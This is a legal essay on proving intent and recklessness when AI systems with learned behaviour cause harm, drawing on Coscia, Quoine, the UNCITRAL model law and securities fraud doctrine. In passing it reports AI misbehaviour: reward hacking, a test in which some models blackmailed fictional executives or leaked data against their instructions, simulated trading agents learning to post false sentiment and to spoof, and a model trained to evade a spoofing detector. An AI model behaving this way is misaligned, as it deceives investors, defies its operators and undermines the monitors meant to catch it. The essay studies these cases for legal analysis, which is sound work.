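# Intent and motive in court when an AI system's behaviour was learned

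## What intent, knowledge and care mean in law, and how they are proved

A prosecutor normally has to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Many civil claims have a similar element. Someone suing for fraud, for example, has to show scienter, meaning that the defendant knew of the falsehood or meant to deceive. "Mental state" is the general term for purpose, knowledge, recklessness and the like. Other claims, above all negligence, depend on whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken.

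Lawyers developed these ideas for human beings and then extended them to companies. An AI system is neither, and it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission of England and Wales points out in *AI and the Law* (2025) that a court therefore has to ask whether some person had the required knowledge, not whether the system did. That person could be the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it to work in a product or process; or the user, who gives it a task. The question is hard to answer when the system does something harmful that none of them asked for.

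### Four levels of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state criminal laws, ranks fault in four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a man sweeps leaves from his yard into a shared drain. The drain clogs, and the next storm floods his neighbour's cellar.

He acts purposely if flooding the cellar is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly if he only wants to get rid of the leaves but is aware that the drain is nearly full, that the storm is an hour away and that a flood is "practically certain". This is true even if he would much prefer the cellar to stay dry. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Memo No 8* (2017) gives the example of a children's rights campaigner who blows up a factory that uses child labour. The campaigner would rather not hurt the night guard, but is practically certain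 that the guard will die, and so kills knowingly.

Suppose the man remembers the drain backing up last November, has heard the forecast, and sweeps anyway, hoping for the best. He is reckless because he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". If none of this crosses his mind, though it should have, he is at most negligent. Under the Code, even negligence requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. A civil court requires only that he fell below the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonable person) and that this lapse caused the damage.

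The biggest step in this ranking is between recklessness and negligence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a prosecution over threatening Facebook messages, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the sender was aware that others could take his words as threats. Negligence was not enough because it is an objective standard, which depends on what a reasonable person would have thought, whatever the defendant thought. A plaintiff suing for negligence over an AI system therefore doesn't have to find an employee who had a guilty state of mind.

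Proof of a higher level of mental state also satisfies a lower one. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness is not enough. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. Courts reach a similar result through wilful blindness, which would apply to our man if he refused to lift the grate because he did not want to see what was under it. Some areas of law go further and use constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they ought to have known.

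"Intent" means different things in different areas of law. In the Code, "with intent" means purposely. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, a defendant also intends a harm if he knew with substantial certainty that it would follow, as Gervais and Nay note in *The Phantom Agent*. The man who merely knows that the cellar will flood therefore intends the flood in his neighbour's lawsuit, but not under the Code.

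Motive is the reason he acts, and it is distinct from his purpose. He may want the cellar flooded because of an old quarrel over a hedge, or because he hopes to buy the house cheaply afterwards, but his purpose is the same in both cases. The D.C. commission's *Third Draft of Report 2* states in its commentary that an ulterior motive, on top of the desire to cause the result, does not prevent a finding of purpose. Motive is still useful as evidence, since jurors more readily believe that a man did something deliberately if they can see why he would. In a few fields, motive is central to the claim. For example, an employer may turn down an applicant for many reasons, but not because of the applicant's race.

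### How courts find a state of mind

The Supreme Court remarked in *Counterman* that direct evidence of a mental state is usually missing, so judges and jurors infer it from other evidence. In the case of the leaves, they might hear about a text to a friend ("wait till it rains"), a weather forecast open on the man's phone, and an empty green-waste bin ten feet from the drain. Each of these has an innocent explanation, but together they may satisfy a civil court, which decides on the balance of probabilities, and perhaps also a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

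Documents supply much of this evidence in commercial cases. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, notes that people leave a trail of e-mails, letters and memos, and that lawyers can cross-examine them. Gervais and Nay observe that criminal courts also infer purpose from repeated behaviour that adapts to obstacles. If the neighbour covers the drain with wire mesh and the man cuts the mesh, he will struggle to claim that he acted absent-mindedly.

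Contract law mostly doesn't require courts to determine what a party privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, the defendant signed a written agreement to sell his farm and later insisted that it had been a joke. The court held him to the sale because what mattered was what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. This approach works fairly well for machines because it relies on outward signs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the US states, provides for contracts that "electronic agents" conclude with no human reviewing them at the time. Gervais and Nay hold that legal intent is more a tool for assigning responsibility than a description of anyone's inner life. On their reading, the decision to deploy the system supplies whatever intent the contract needs.

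### Giving a company a mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts rely on attribution, which means treating one actor's conduct or mental state, here an employee's, as another's. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, traces the American rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision against the New York Central railroad. Prosecutors had charged the company and its assistant traffic manager under laws against rebates to favoured shippers. The railroad argued that a corporation should not be criminally liable for the acts of individual employees, and lost. A US company is now criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, and civil law has a parallel rule for employees' wrongs. English criminal law is narrower. According to the Law Commission, prosecutors generally have to find a relevant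 individual whose acts and state of mind they can attribute to the company, unless a statute provides another route.

Both approaches are hard to apply when no single employee knew enough. If a gardening firm had cleared the leaves, the scheduler might have known about the storm and one gardener might have known that the drain was nearly full, while a third employee, who knew neither, did the sweeping. It would then be unclear whether the firm knew that the cellar would flood.

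In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a jury to combine what a bank's employees knew and treat it as the bank's own knowledge. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash using several cheques at a time, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal rules required. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

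Another court accepted an objection like the bank's. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out a judgment against a government contractor because the jury had received a similar instruction. The case arose under the False Claims Act, which requires at least deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Pooling employees' knowledge would let the government prove scienter by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", a phrase from the ruling quoted in Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010).

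These two rulings conflict less than they appear to. They concern different statutes, one criminal and one civil, and the prosecutors in the bank case did not have to rely only on combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that the head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The conviction might well have survived on such evidence without combining employees' knowledge. The trial judge also did not let jurors find wilfulness by adding together different employees' states of mind. They had to find either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. The remaining disagreement still matters for AI developers, who divide their work as finely as any bank. One team may design the training, another may notice odd behaviour in testing,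 and a third may know where the customer plans to use the product.

### Acting through someone or something else

Suppose the man instead tells a hired gardener that the drain is brand new and will take anything, and the gardener believes him and sweeps the leaves in. The gardener has performed the act innocently, and only the man, who did not perform it, has a guilty mind.

Criminal law can combine one person's mental state with another's act. Under Washington State's statute, *Liability for conduct of another*, a person is accountable for a crime if he or she has the mental state that the crime requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out. The federal provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or she did it directly. Its official note mentions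 "an innocent agent or instrumentality", which could include a thing, while Washington's wording covers only a person. The difference probably matters little, because someone who uses a plain tool commits the crime directly. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, falls somewhere between a tool and a person. Whichever it is treated as, a user who deliberately sets one to flood a cellar is responsible for the flood.

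But the rule only connects a guilty mind to an act that someone or something else performed. If neither the man nor the gardener meant harm or knew of any risk, there is no guilty mind to connect to the act.

### Written rules and trained models

A robot could do the sweeping instead. In an older design, a programmer writes each of its rules, and one might be "if the bin is full, push the leaves into the nearest drain." Such a program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. More usefully for a court, the rule is stored in a file, often with a record of who wrote it and who asked for it. It is at least as good evidence as the text message about the rain.

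A trained model contains no such line. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, potentially trillions of them, that are adjusted during training. To train a language model, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text. The model predicts what comes next, and after each error the training software shifts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. The developer or another company may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a style or a job. Many systems also learn from reward. The model attempts a task, a test or a human rater scores the attempt, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses how attempts are scored, but not the method the model learns for scoring well.

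The new robot may be rewarded for the amount of bare ground its camera detects. After thousands of practice runs it shoves leaves down drains, because that clears the ground faster than trips to the bin. The Law Commission uses the standard term, reward hacking, for a system that optimises an outcome in a way its developers did not intend and may not have expected. A surprising result does not by itself show that something went wrong, because a large part of what developers want from training is solutions that programmers would not have thought of. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, made a move that expert observers thought unwise until it helped to win the game, and nobody had taught it that strategy.

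After training, the system also receives written instructions, which influence its behaviour without fully determining it. The system prompt is standing text from the developer or deployer that accompanies every task ("you are a booking assistant; never share customer data"), and the task prompt is what the user types. Both are good evidence of what their writers wanted but poorer evidence of what the system will do, because its response also depends on its training and the same words can produce different outputs on different occasions. The Law Commission describes a test in which a developer gave 16 models access to e-mail inside a fictional company. Some of them blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors even when the instructions expressly forbade it. In a real dispute, the deployer could fairly cite such an instruction as evidence of its good intentions.

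### Where the evidence runs out

The neighbour's lawyer could read the older robot's rule and question the programmer, but the new robot has no rule about drains, and perhaps no one at the company thought about them. Bathaee concludes that "little can be inferred about the intent or conduct of the humans" who created or deployed such a system, since they may have been unable to foresee what it would do.

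The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell more. English law makes it an offence to make false statements knowingly or recklessly to get someone to enter certain financial agreements. Knowledge is hard to prove because no employee read the messages. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. This is also hard to prove if the risk looked remote after careful development and testing. If neither can be proved, there is no criminal liability, even though investors relied on false statements.

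Bathaee's conclusion holds best for intent and is too strong for knowledge and negligence. If a tester watched the robot block a drain and the company shipped it anyway, the company is much like the man who remembered last November, and the tester's report is the kind of document courts have always used. Negligence requires less still. The Law Commission notes that the exact mechanism of a harm need not be foreseeable, so long as the harm falls within a foreseeable risk of the activity, and that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". A company that took every reasonable precaution would still have a defence, because it would not have breached its duty of care. The neighbour with the wet cellar may therefore have a workable negligence claim but no prospect of proving that anyone intended the flood.

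## Coscia and Quoine: reading intent from written program rules

Courts have an easier task when a person wrote the rule that caused the harm. In Coscia, a US criminal case, a jury convicted a commodities trader largely because of what he had instructed his trading programs to do. In Quoine, a Singapore contract case, judges had to decide what a cryptocurrency trader knew about sales that his software made overnight, with nobody watching. Both men used deterministic programs, and the software's designer gave evidence in both trials.

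### Coscia: orders designed to be cancelled

Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone fills it. Congress made it a crime in 2010. The federal appeals ruling in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017) explains it with an example about corn. A trader wants to buy corn futures (contracts for later delivery) at $3.00 a bushel, but the market price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then offers large quantities for sale at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a glut, and the price falls. Once his small order goes through, he cancels the large ones. He can then run the scheme in reverse to sell his corn at $3.10.

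Michael Coscia used a computer to spoof markets for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, which took about two-thirds of a second, he sold five contracts at a price he had pushed up, offered 184 contracts to push it down again, and bought five back for slightly less. He did this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence.

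Coscia's trading history showed that he had cancelled nearly all his large orders. The jury had to decide whether he already intended to cancel them when he placed them. Cancelling is normal in this business, and Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Some lawful orders also have cancellation built in, such as a "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless someone fills all of it immediately. But a trader who places one wants it to go through, whereas the court found that Coscia never wanted his large orders to go through.

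The order statistics countered the 98% argument by showing that Coscia differed from other fast traders who cancelled a lot. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A compliance director from another exchange testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate, and that Coscia was the only person he had looked at who had two. The figures don't prove that Coscia planned the cancellations, though, because a trader who kept losing his nerve over big positions might produce similar ones.

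Coscia's plan was written into the programs' rules. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when the small order had been completely filled, or when someone began to fill a large order. The time limit alone proves little, since a fast trader may not want an old price to stand. The last rule is much harder to explain, because someone who wants to sell fifty contracts doesn't withdraw the offer when a buyer takes the first five. Asked in a deposition why the small orders had no such rule, Coscia answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that it reduced his risk. The rules were written before any order went out, so any intent to cancel that they showed predated the orders. The Seventh Circuit held that, read together, the rules "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

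The prosecution still had to connect the rules to Coscia, who had not designed the programs. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park understood him to want other firms' algorithms to react. This testimony showed that the scheme was Coscia's idea and why he wanted it. The spoofing charge required only an intent to cancel, whatever the motive, but the fraud charge required an intent to deceive, which is the only purpose of a decoy. The fraud ruling still stands. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in 2025 the same court rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that spoofing was not fraud.

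The judges remarked that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing. They were reviewing a verdict, so they only had to ask whether a rational jury could have reached it. But some of the evidence mattered more than the rest. Even without Park's testimony, the prosecution would have had programs that Coscia had commissioned and used, with rules that could only serve a plan to cancel orders. If the prosecution had only had the statistics, his defence would have been far stronger, which is why Bathaee contrasts the case with trading systems that learn.

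The court also treated every order the programs sent as one that Coscia placed, with the intent he had when he commissioned the programs. He did not form a new intention for each of the 450,000 orders, but with fixed rules this hardly matters, because the programs could not depart from the plan he had approved.

### Quoine: ten bitcoin for one ether

Coscia's programs did what he wanted, but in the Singapore case a program followed its rules and produced a result its author had barely thought about. B2C2, a trading firm, traded cryptocurrencies on an exchange run by Quoine. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin each, so B2C2 had sold it at roughly 250 times the market price.

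Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. The program stopped placing new orders, and the order book (the list of open offers to buy and sell) slowly emptied. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. With so few orders left, Quoine's system wrongly flagged their accounts as ones that might not cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin.

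Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had chosen that number. His software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run on an empty order book, so he gave it a fallback, which he called a "deep price". He started with a very high figure, cut it to 50 bitcoin and then settled on 10.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, which made a filled order irreversible. It won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the contract claim by four judges to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

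Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract it made by mistake. Singapore has two versions. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice, a court can set the contract aside if the other party had only constructive knowledge, meaning it should have known of the mistake. That party must also have behaved unconscionably.

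The common-law version covers mistakes about the terms of a deal but not about the circumstances. The standard illustration is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. He had to pay if he merely believed the oats were old, even if the farmer noticed his error, but there was no contract if he believed the farmer was promising him old oats and the farmer knew he believed this.

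Pulsar and Tomita were in the same position as the trainer who merely misjudged the oats. Quoine's system had placed orders for them at the best available price, and they got that price. Because their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, the common-law defence failed. The majority left open whether equity might cover a wider range of mistakes, so it went on to consider what B2C2 knew.

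### What the programmer knew, and when

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. If courts looked only at that moment, a firm that trades by algorithm could never be found to have known of the other side's mistake, however gross. Low and Mik, two commentators the court quoted, thought this could not be right.

Because a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote, the majority could work backwards from the output to the programmer and ask what he knew. They considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed. They started with the programming because his reasons for the rule were most definite then, and continued up to the contract to catch anyone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it.

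The question was whether Boonen, when he wrote the deep price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had found that he was not. Boonen knew that the order book might empty and that his software would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but he thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not worked out what might cause one. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something extraordinary happened. He had not considered customers trading on borrowed money, and there was no evidence that he learned of Quoine's fault before the trades.

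At 6.15 the next morning the programmer sent Quoine an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that the e-mail showed he had recognised the mistake. The majority said it came too late to count and, if anything, helped him, because it did not look like the reaction of someone who had designed software to exploit a breakdown.

Low and Mik also objected that a programmer cannot know of a future mistake unless he can predict the future. The majority answered that he need only have the relevant type of mistake in mind. Yet when they applied the test, they said that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the failure of Quoine's program to the sales at the deep price, which describes this particular mistake rather than a type. If the question is whether anyone would knowingly pay 250 times the market price, the case is closer than the majority made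 it look, and Thorley called this the most troubling aspect of the case. B2C2 would probably have won anyway, since both courts accepted that Boonen had not set out to exploit anyone.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the buyers' mistake did not concern a term of the contract, so only equity could help them. But he thought it wrong to judge Boonen's state of mind in advance and in the abstract. He argued that the majority's approach required Quoine to prove either that Boonen foresaw this very breakdown, which was impossible, or that he knew every sale at his deep price would result from a mistake. When people deal with each other directly, courts consider what was happening in the market at the time. Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason for courts to stop considering those circumstances because the parties had used them.

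He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. If so, a court could reverse the trades, as long as this did not harm third parties. Under that test, Boonen's e-mail was the best evidence in the case, because it showed that B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a human looked. Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. He pointed out that the same question would have arisen if a mouse had eaten through the cable and nobody had been at fault.

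The majority found it "wholly artificial" to imagine what human traders would have done. The parties had chosen to let algorithms trade for them and could have negotiated a right to review the results.

The majority's approach and Lord Mance's would agree on some variations of the facts and differ on others. If Boonen had noticed the order book emptying that evening, understood why and left his software running to profit from it, he would very likely have lost under either. If the price of ether had really soared on every exchange overnight, B2C2 would have kept its bitcoin under either, since there would have been no error to recognise. A breakdown that led to sales at 0.06 bitcoin would be harder to decide under Lord Mance's test, which works only when the error is obvious. A price half as high again as the market's might come from a fault or just from a bad night's trading. The majority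 could decide that case as they decided the real one.

Resale can also make trades difficult to reverse. Before Quoine reversed these trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that this prevented a reversal, but it easily could in a market where programs resell within seconds. Lord Mance's answer is still the fairer one here, because B2C2 gained about 3,080 bitcoin through what its own director recognised as somebody else's breakdown.

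### If the software had learned its price

Both Singapore courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal said the deterministic nature of B2C2's software was significant to its analysis, and it offered no test for other kinds of software. It added that legislation might be the better route if the law needed a more fundamental redesign. Lord Mance wanted the law to adapt to artificial intelligence, but he too was deciding a case about fixed rules.

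The majority used "deterministic" to cover two properties, repeatable output and rules that a person wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, also combines the two. But a trained model with fixed parameters, run without randomness, gives repeatable output even though nobody wrote its rules. The majority's argument depends on a person having written the rules, so repeatable output alone is not enough to support it.

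Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on years of trading records and rewarded it for profit. The model learns to ask 10 bitcoin for an ether whenever the order book is nearly empty, because in the records most buyers at such times were forced to buy at any price. Nobody at B2C2 chose that price or knows about it. The other facts of the case stay the same.

The contracts probably still form, since both sides chose to let computers deal for them. There is some doubt, because the majority said the parties were content to abide by their algorithms at least within their "programmed parameters", and a trained model has no written limits except those that someone adds around it. The buyers' mistake is the same.

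The reasoning fails at the next step, where the judges infer the programmer's knowledge from the output. Boonen could explain why he had chosen 10 and not 50, and Quoine's lawyers could challenge his explanation. The developer of the learned system can explain the data and the reward, but not why the system set that price. The majority began by asking why someone had programmed the algorithm to produce this output, but nobody programmed the learned system to produce its price.

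B2C2 would therefore win more easily than it actually did, even though its software would be making money from buyers in trouble, which Boonen never set out to do. This is very close to the immunity that Low and Mik thought could not be right.

Parts of the majority's test would still apply. If an employee saw the strange quotes in a test and left the model running to profit from them, that knowledge would count, because it came before the contract. Quoine could also argue that the firm should have known about the quotes, because a reasonable firm would have tried the model on an empty order book before using it. But equity also requires unconscionable conduct, and it is doubtful whether a firm acts unconscionably if it merely ought to have known. The majority noticed this tension in the law and left it unresolved.

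Lord Mance's test would work as before, because it concerns the trade rather than the code. But it can only undo a bargain. It does not identify anyone who intended the harm or knew of it beforehand, so it would not have helped Coscia's prosecutors.

### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can enact. Its rules do not depend on how the software works, and they expressly include non-deterministic systems. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

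Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an output is. Without such an agreement, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot disown it solely because it was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The learned offer of ether at 10 bitcoin would therefore be B2C2's offer, and a court would not have to determine what anyone was thinking.

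Unlike the attribution courts use for companies, article 7 transfers only the action, not anyone's knowledge. The drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which is similar to the majority's approach in Singapore. They left the rule out because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, so judges will have to work out state of mind case by case.

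Article 8, an optional provision, covers unexpected outputs. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. In the Quoine case, Pulsar could hardly have expected its account to buy ether at 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 knew this depends on when its knowledge is assessed. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they were made, which is the same problem the majority faced. By morning Boonen had sent his e-mail, which Lord Mance considered decisive. Neither the article nor UNCITRAL's commentary on it specifies which time counts. The phrase "not entitled to rely" perhaps fits the later time better, since B2C2 was relying on the trades when it sued.

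Article 8 has the advantage that nobody needs to find out who wrote a price, or whether anyone did. It may still give little protection to a firm whose trained model makes a ruinous offer. If the firm uses the model because it finds strategies no programmer would think of, the firm will struggle to argue that it could not have expected an unusual offer.

The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, and Quoine's term making filled orders irreversible might have done so. Much will therefore depend on what businesses write into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses with UNCITRAL, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved their working draft of May 2026.

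Terms agreed between private parties cannot decide a fraud or spoofing charge. Under Article 10 of the model law, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system. But if the rule requires intent, as the ban on spoofing does, whoever brings the case must still prove that a person had that intent.

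## A trading network that teaches itself: securities fraud and market manipulation

In 2018 Bathaee described a hypothetical case in which such a person would be hard to find. A designer builds a neural network, a type of trained model, to trade shares. His only instruction to it is to make a profit, and he gives it share prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it makes money steadily. It places orders very fast, lets some go through and withdraws others. It has also learned to repost news articles, often just before and after it trades. The designer can see all of this, but he can't tell what the reposts do for the strategy or why the network withdraws some orders and not others.

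Then a share the network often trades crashes within seconds, and the network makes a profit. Investors find out and sue. They say the withdrawn orders were fakes, as Coscia's were, and that some of the reposted articles were false.

### The investors' claim

The investors would sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, the main American rules against securities fraud. Most parts of the claim are not much harder to prove than they would be against a human trader. The investors must show a false or misleading statement that matters to people trading the share, or a manipulative act, and a connection with buying or selling securities. The false articles and the timing of the trades probably satisfy both requirements. The designer may argue that a repost is somebody else's statement, but it appeared on his account. The investors also have to show that the fraud caused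 their loss, so economists would argue about what else might have made the price crash.

Reliance is somewhat harder to prove, because it requires that investors acted on the false statement, and few of them will have read the posts. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts may presume reliance on public statements when a share trades in an efficient market, because the price reflects them. If that presumption is not available and the investor also trades by neural network, Bathaee points out that the investor might be unable to show that a statement affected its purchase, unless it kept a copy of its network from that day for an expert to test.

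The claim fails on scienter, which requires more than carelessness. The designer will say that he never built the network to repost anything or to place fake orders, and he may truthfully add that the reposting surprised him. The network could not check whether an article was true and learned only what happened after it reposted one. Coscia's jury had the program's rules and its designer's testimony, but this case has no equivalent of either. A federal statute also requires investors to include in their complaint facts that strongly suggest scienter. They normally cannot get the defendant's documents at that stage, so a judge may dismiss the case before any expert has examined the network.

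### Effect, basis and gatekeeping

Bathaee sorts the law's intent tests into three kinds and argues that all of them fail when applied to opaque systems. The trading case involves what he calls effect intent, which asks whether the defendant meant to bring about an unlawful result. For example, manipulation under the commodities laws requires that the defendant had the "purpose or conscious object" of moving the price.

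Basis intent concerns the reasons for an action or a belief. Suppose a bank uses AI to value the houses behind a mortgage-backed security and publishes the values. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion the speaker sincerely held is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how it was formed. An investor may suspect that the system ignored floor area. The bank can reply that the system received the floor area of every house, but nobody can say how much weight the system gave it.

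A gatekeeping intent requirement keeps a claim out of court unless the plaintiff can show intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law with racially unequal effects is unconstitutional only if there was discriminatory intent. Bathaee imagines a judge who follows sentencing software trained on decades of biased sentences. The software may use postcode as a stand-in for race, even though the judge did not intend this.

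The tests fail more badly when the system is more opaque. Nobody can work out how a strong black box reached a decision, even afterwards, or which information mattered most. Experts can probe a weak black box and roughly rank the factors it takes into account. Bathaee doubted that even a weak black box would help the investors much, because an expert might learn which sort of article the network tended to repost, but not what strategy the reposting served.

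Bathaee is too pessimistic about holding the bank liable. *Omnicare* gives the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors expect some real inquiry behind such a statement, and they would presumably expect some behind a house valuation too. A court can use witnesses and documents to determine whether the bank tested its software, without knowing anything about floor area. In Bathaee's example, the bank escapes liability largely because he assumes it did the testing properly.

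### Networks that learned to manipulate

Two simulations by the computer scientist David Byrd suggest that a designer who says "I never told it to do that" could be telling the truth.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) is the closer of the two to Bathaee's case. Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and an index fund, and added two traders of his own. The first learned by trial and error, and its only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. About every thirty seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive". A language model then wrote a social media post in that mood. The second followed fixed rules, buying when recent posts were positive and selling when they were negative.

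The first trader learned to choose moods for its posts that pushed the second into trades that benefited the first. Its average profit was about 50% higher than in a comparison run without the posts, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The second trader's losses grew by 14%. Some posts also contained false information. One accused other traders of a "pump and dump" (talking up a share in order to sell it) and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

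Byrd's experiment favoured the manipulator. The victim relied on whatever it read and could not learn to stop, and Byrd measured the profits on the same hours of trading that the learner had practised on. He also gave the learner the mood control, but Bathaee's designer did roughly the same when he connected a Twitter account to a system rewarded for profit.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes an earlier simulation involving fake orders, in which a learning trader competed with about a thousand simulated ones. The trader made around $400 a day when it couldn't cancel orders. When Byrd let it place bids just below the market price and cancel them, its average profit rose to between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of the bids. A separate detector scored its behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). Its average score was 0.755, not far below the 0.842 of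 a program Byrd had written to spoof.

Byrd also tried cutting the trader's reward whenever the detector suspected spoofing. The trader still made about $20,000 a day, and its score fell to 0.07. The detector could recognise only the kind of spoofing he had shown it, so it might miss a cleverer scheme. Still, a plaintiff could cite this reward cut as a precaution a careful firm might have taken.

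Some reports of learned manipulation are weaker evidence than they look. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on AI in finance, mentions a model that learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary trading. According to Byrd, the researchers who built that model trained it against a detector so that it would learn to evade detection. Evidence that a designer had done this would help a prosecutor prove the designer's intent.

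### Recklessness, and what the designer sees later

Federal appeals courts accept recklessness as scienter under Rule 10b-5, so investors may not have to prove that the designer wanted to deceive anyone. Many of these courts require an extreme form of recklessness, in which the defendant knew of the danger of misleading investors or the danger was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

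Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), discussed liability for trading models in a speech at Yale. Gensler (2024), *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, borrowed a division of harms into programmable, predictable and unpredictable. Programmable harm, where someone optimises an algorithm to defraud people, is fraud. For predictable harm, he asked whether the firm had recklessly or knowingly disregarded foreseeable risks when it deployed the model, and whether it had tested the model, monitored it and set limits that took account of the rules on spoofing and fraud. In his view, a firm that deploys a model that keeps learning does so knowingly, so it still has to restrain the model. He left truly unpredictable harm to the courts, but thought that most opportunities for manipulation fell outside that category.

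This was one official's opinion, as he said, but it fits the reposting fairly well. The designer let a system publish to investors, rewarded it for profit and did nothing to check whether the posts were true. In 2018 the designer could plausibly have said that the danger never occurred to him. That is harder to believe now, particularly if someone at his firm circulated an article about Byrd's results. The investors would need such evidence, because recklessness depends on what he was aware of. If he never heard of the experiment, its publication shows only that he should have known of the danger. That could support a finding of negligence, which Gensler noted is enough under some securities laws.

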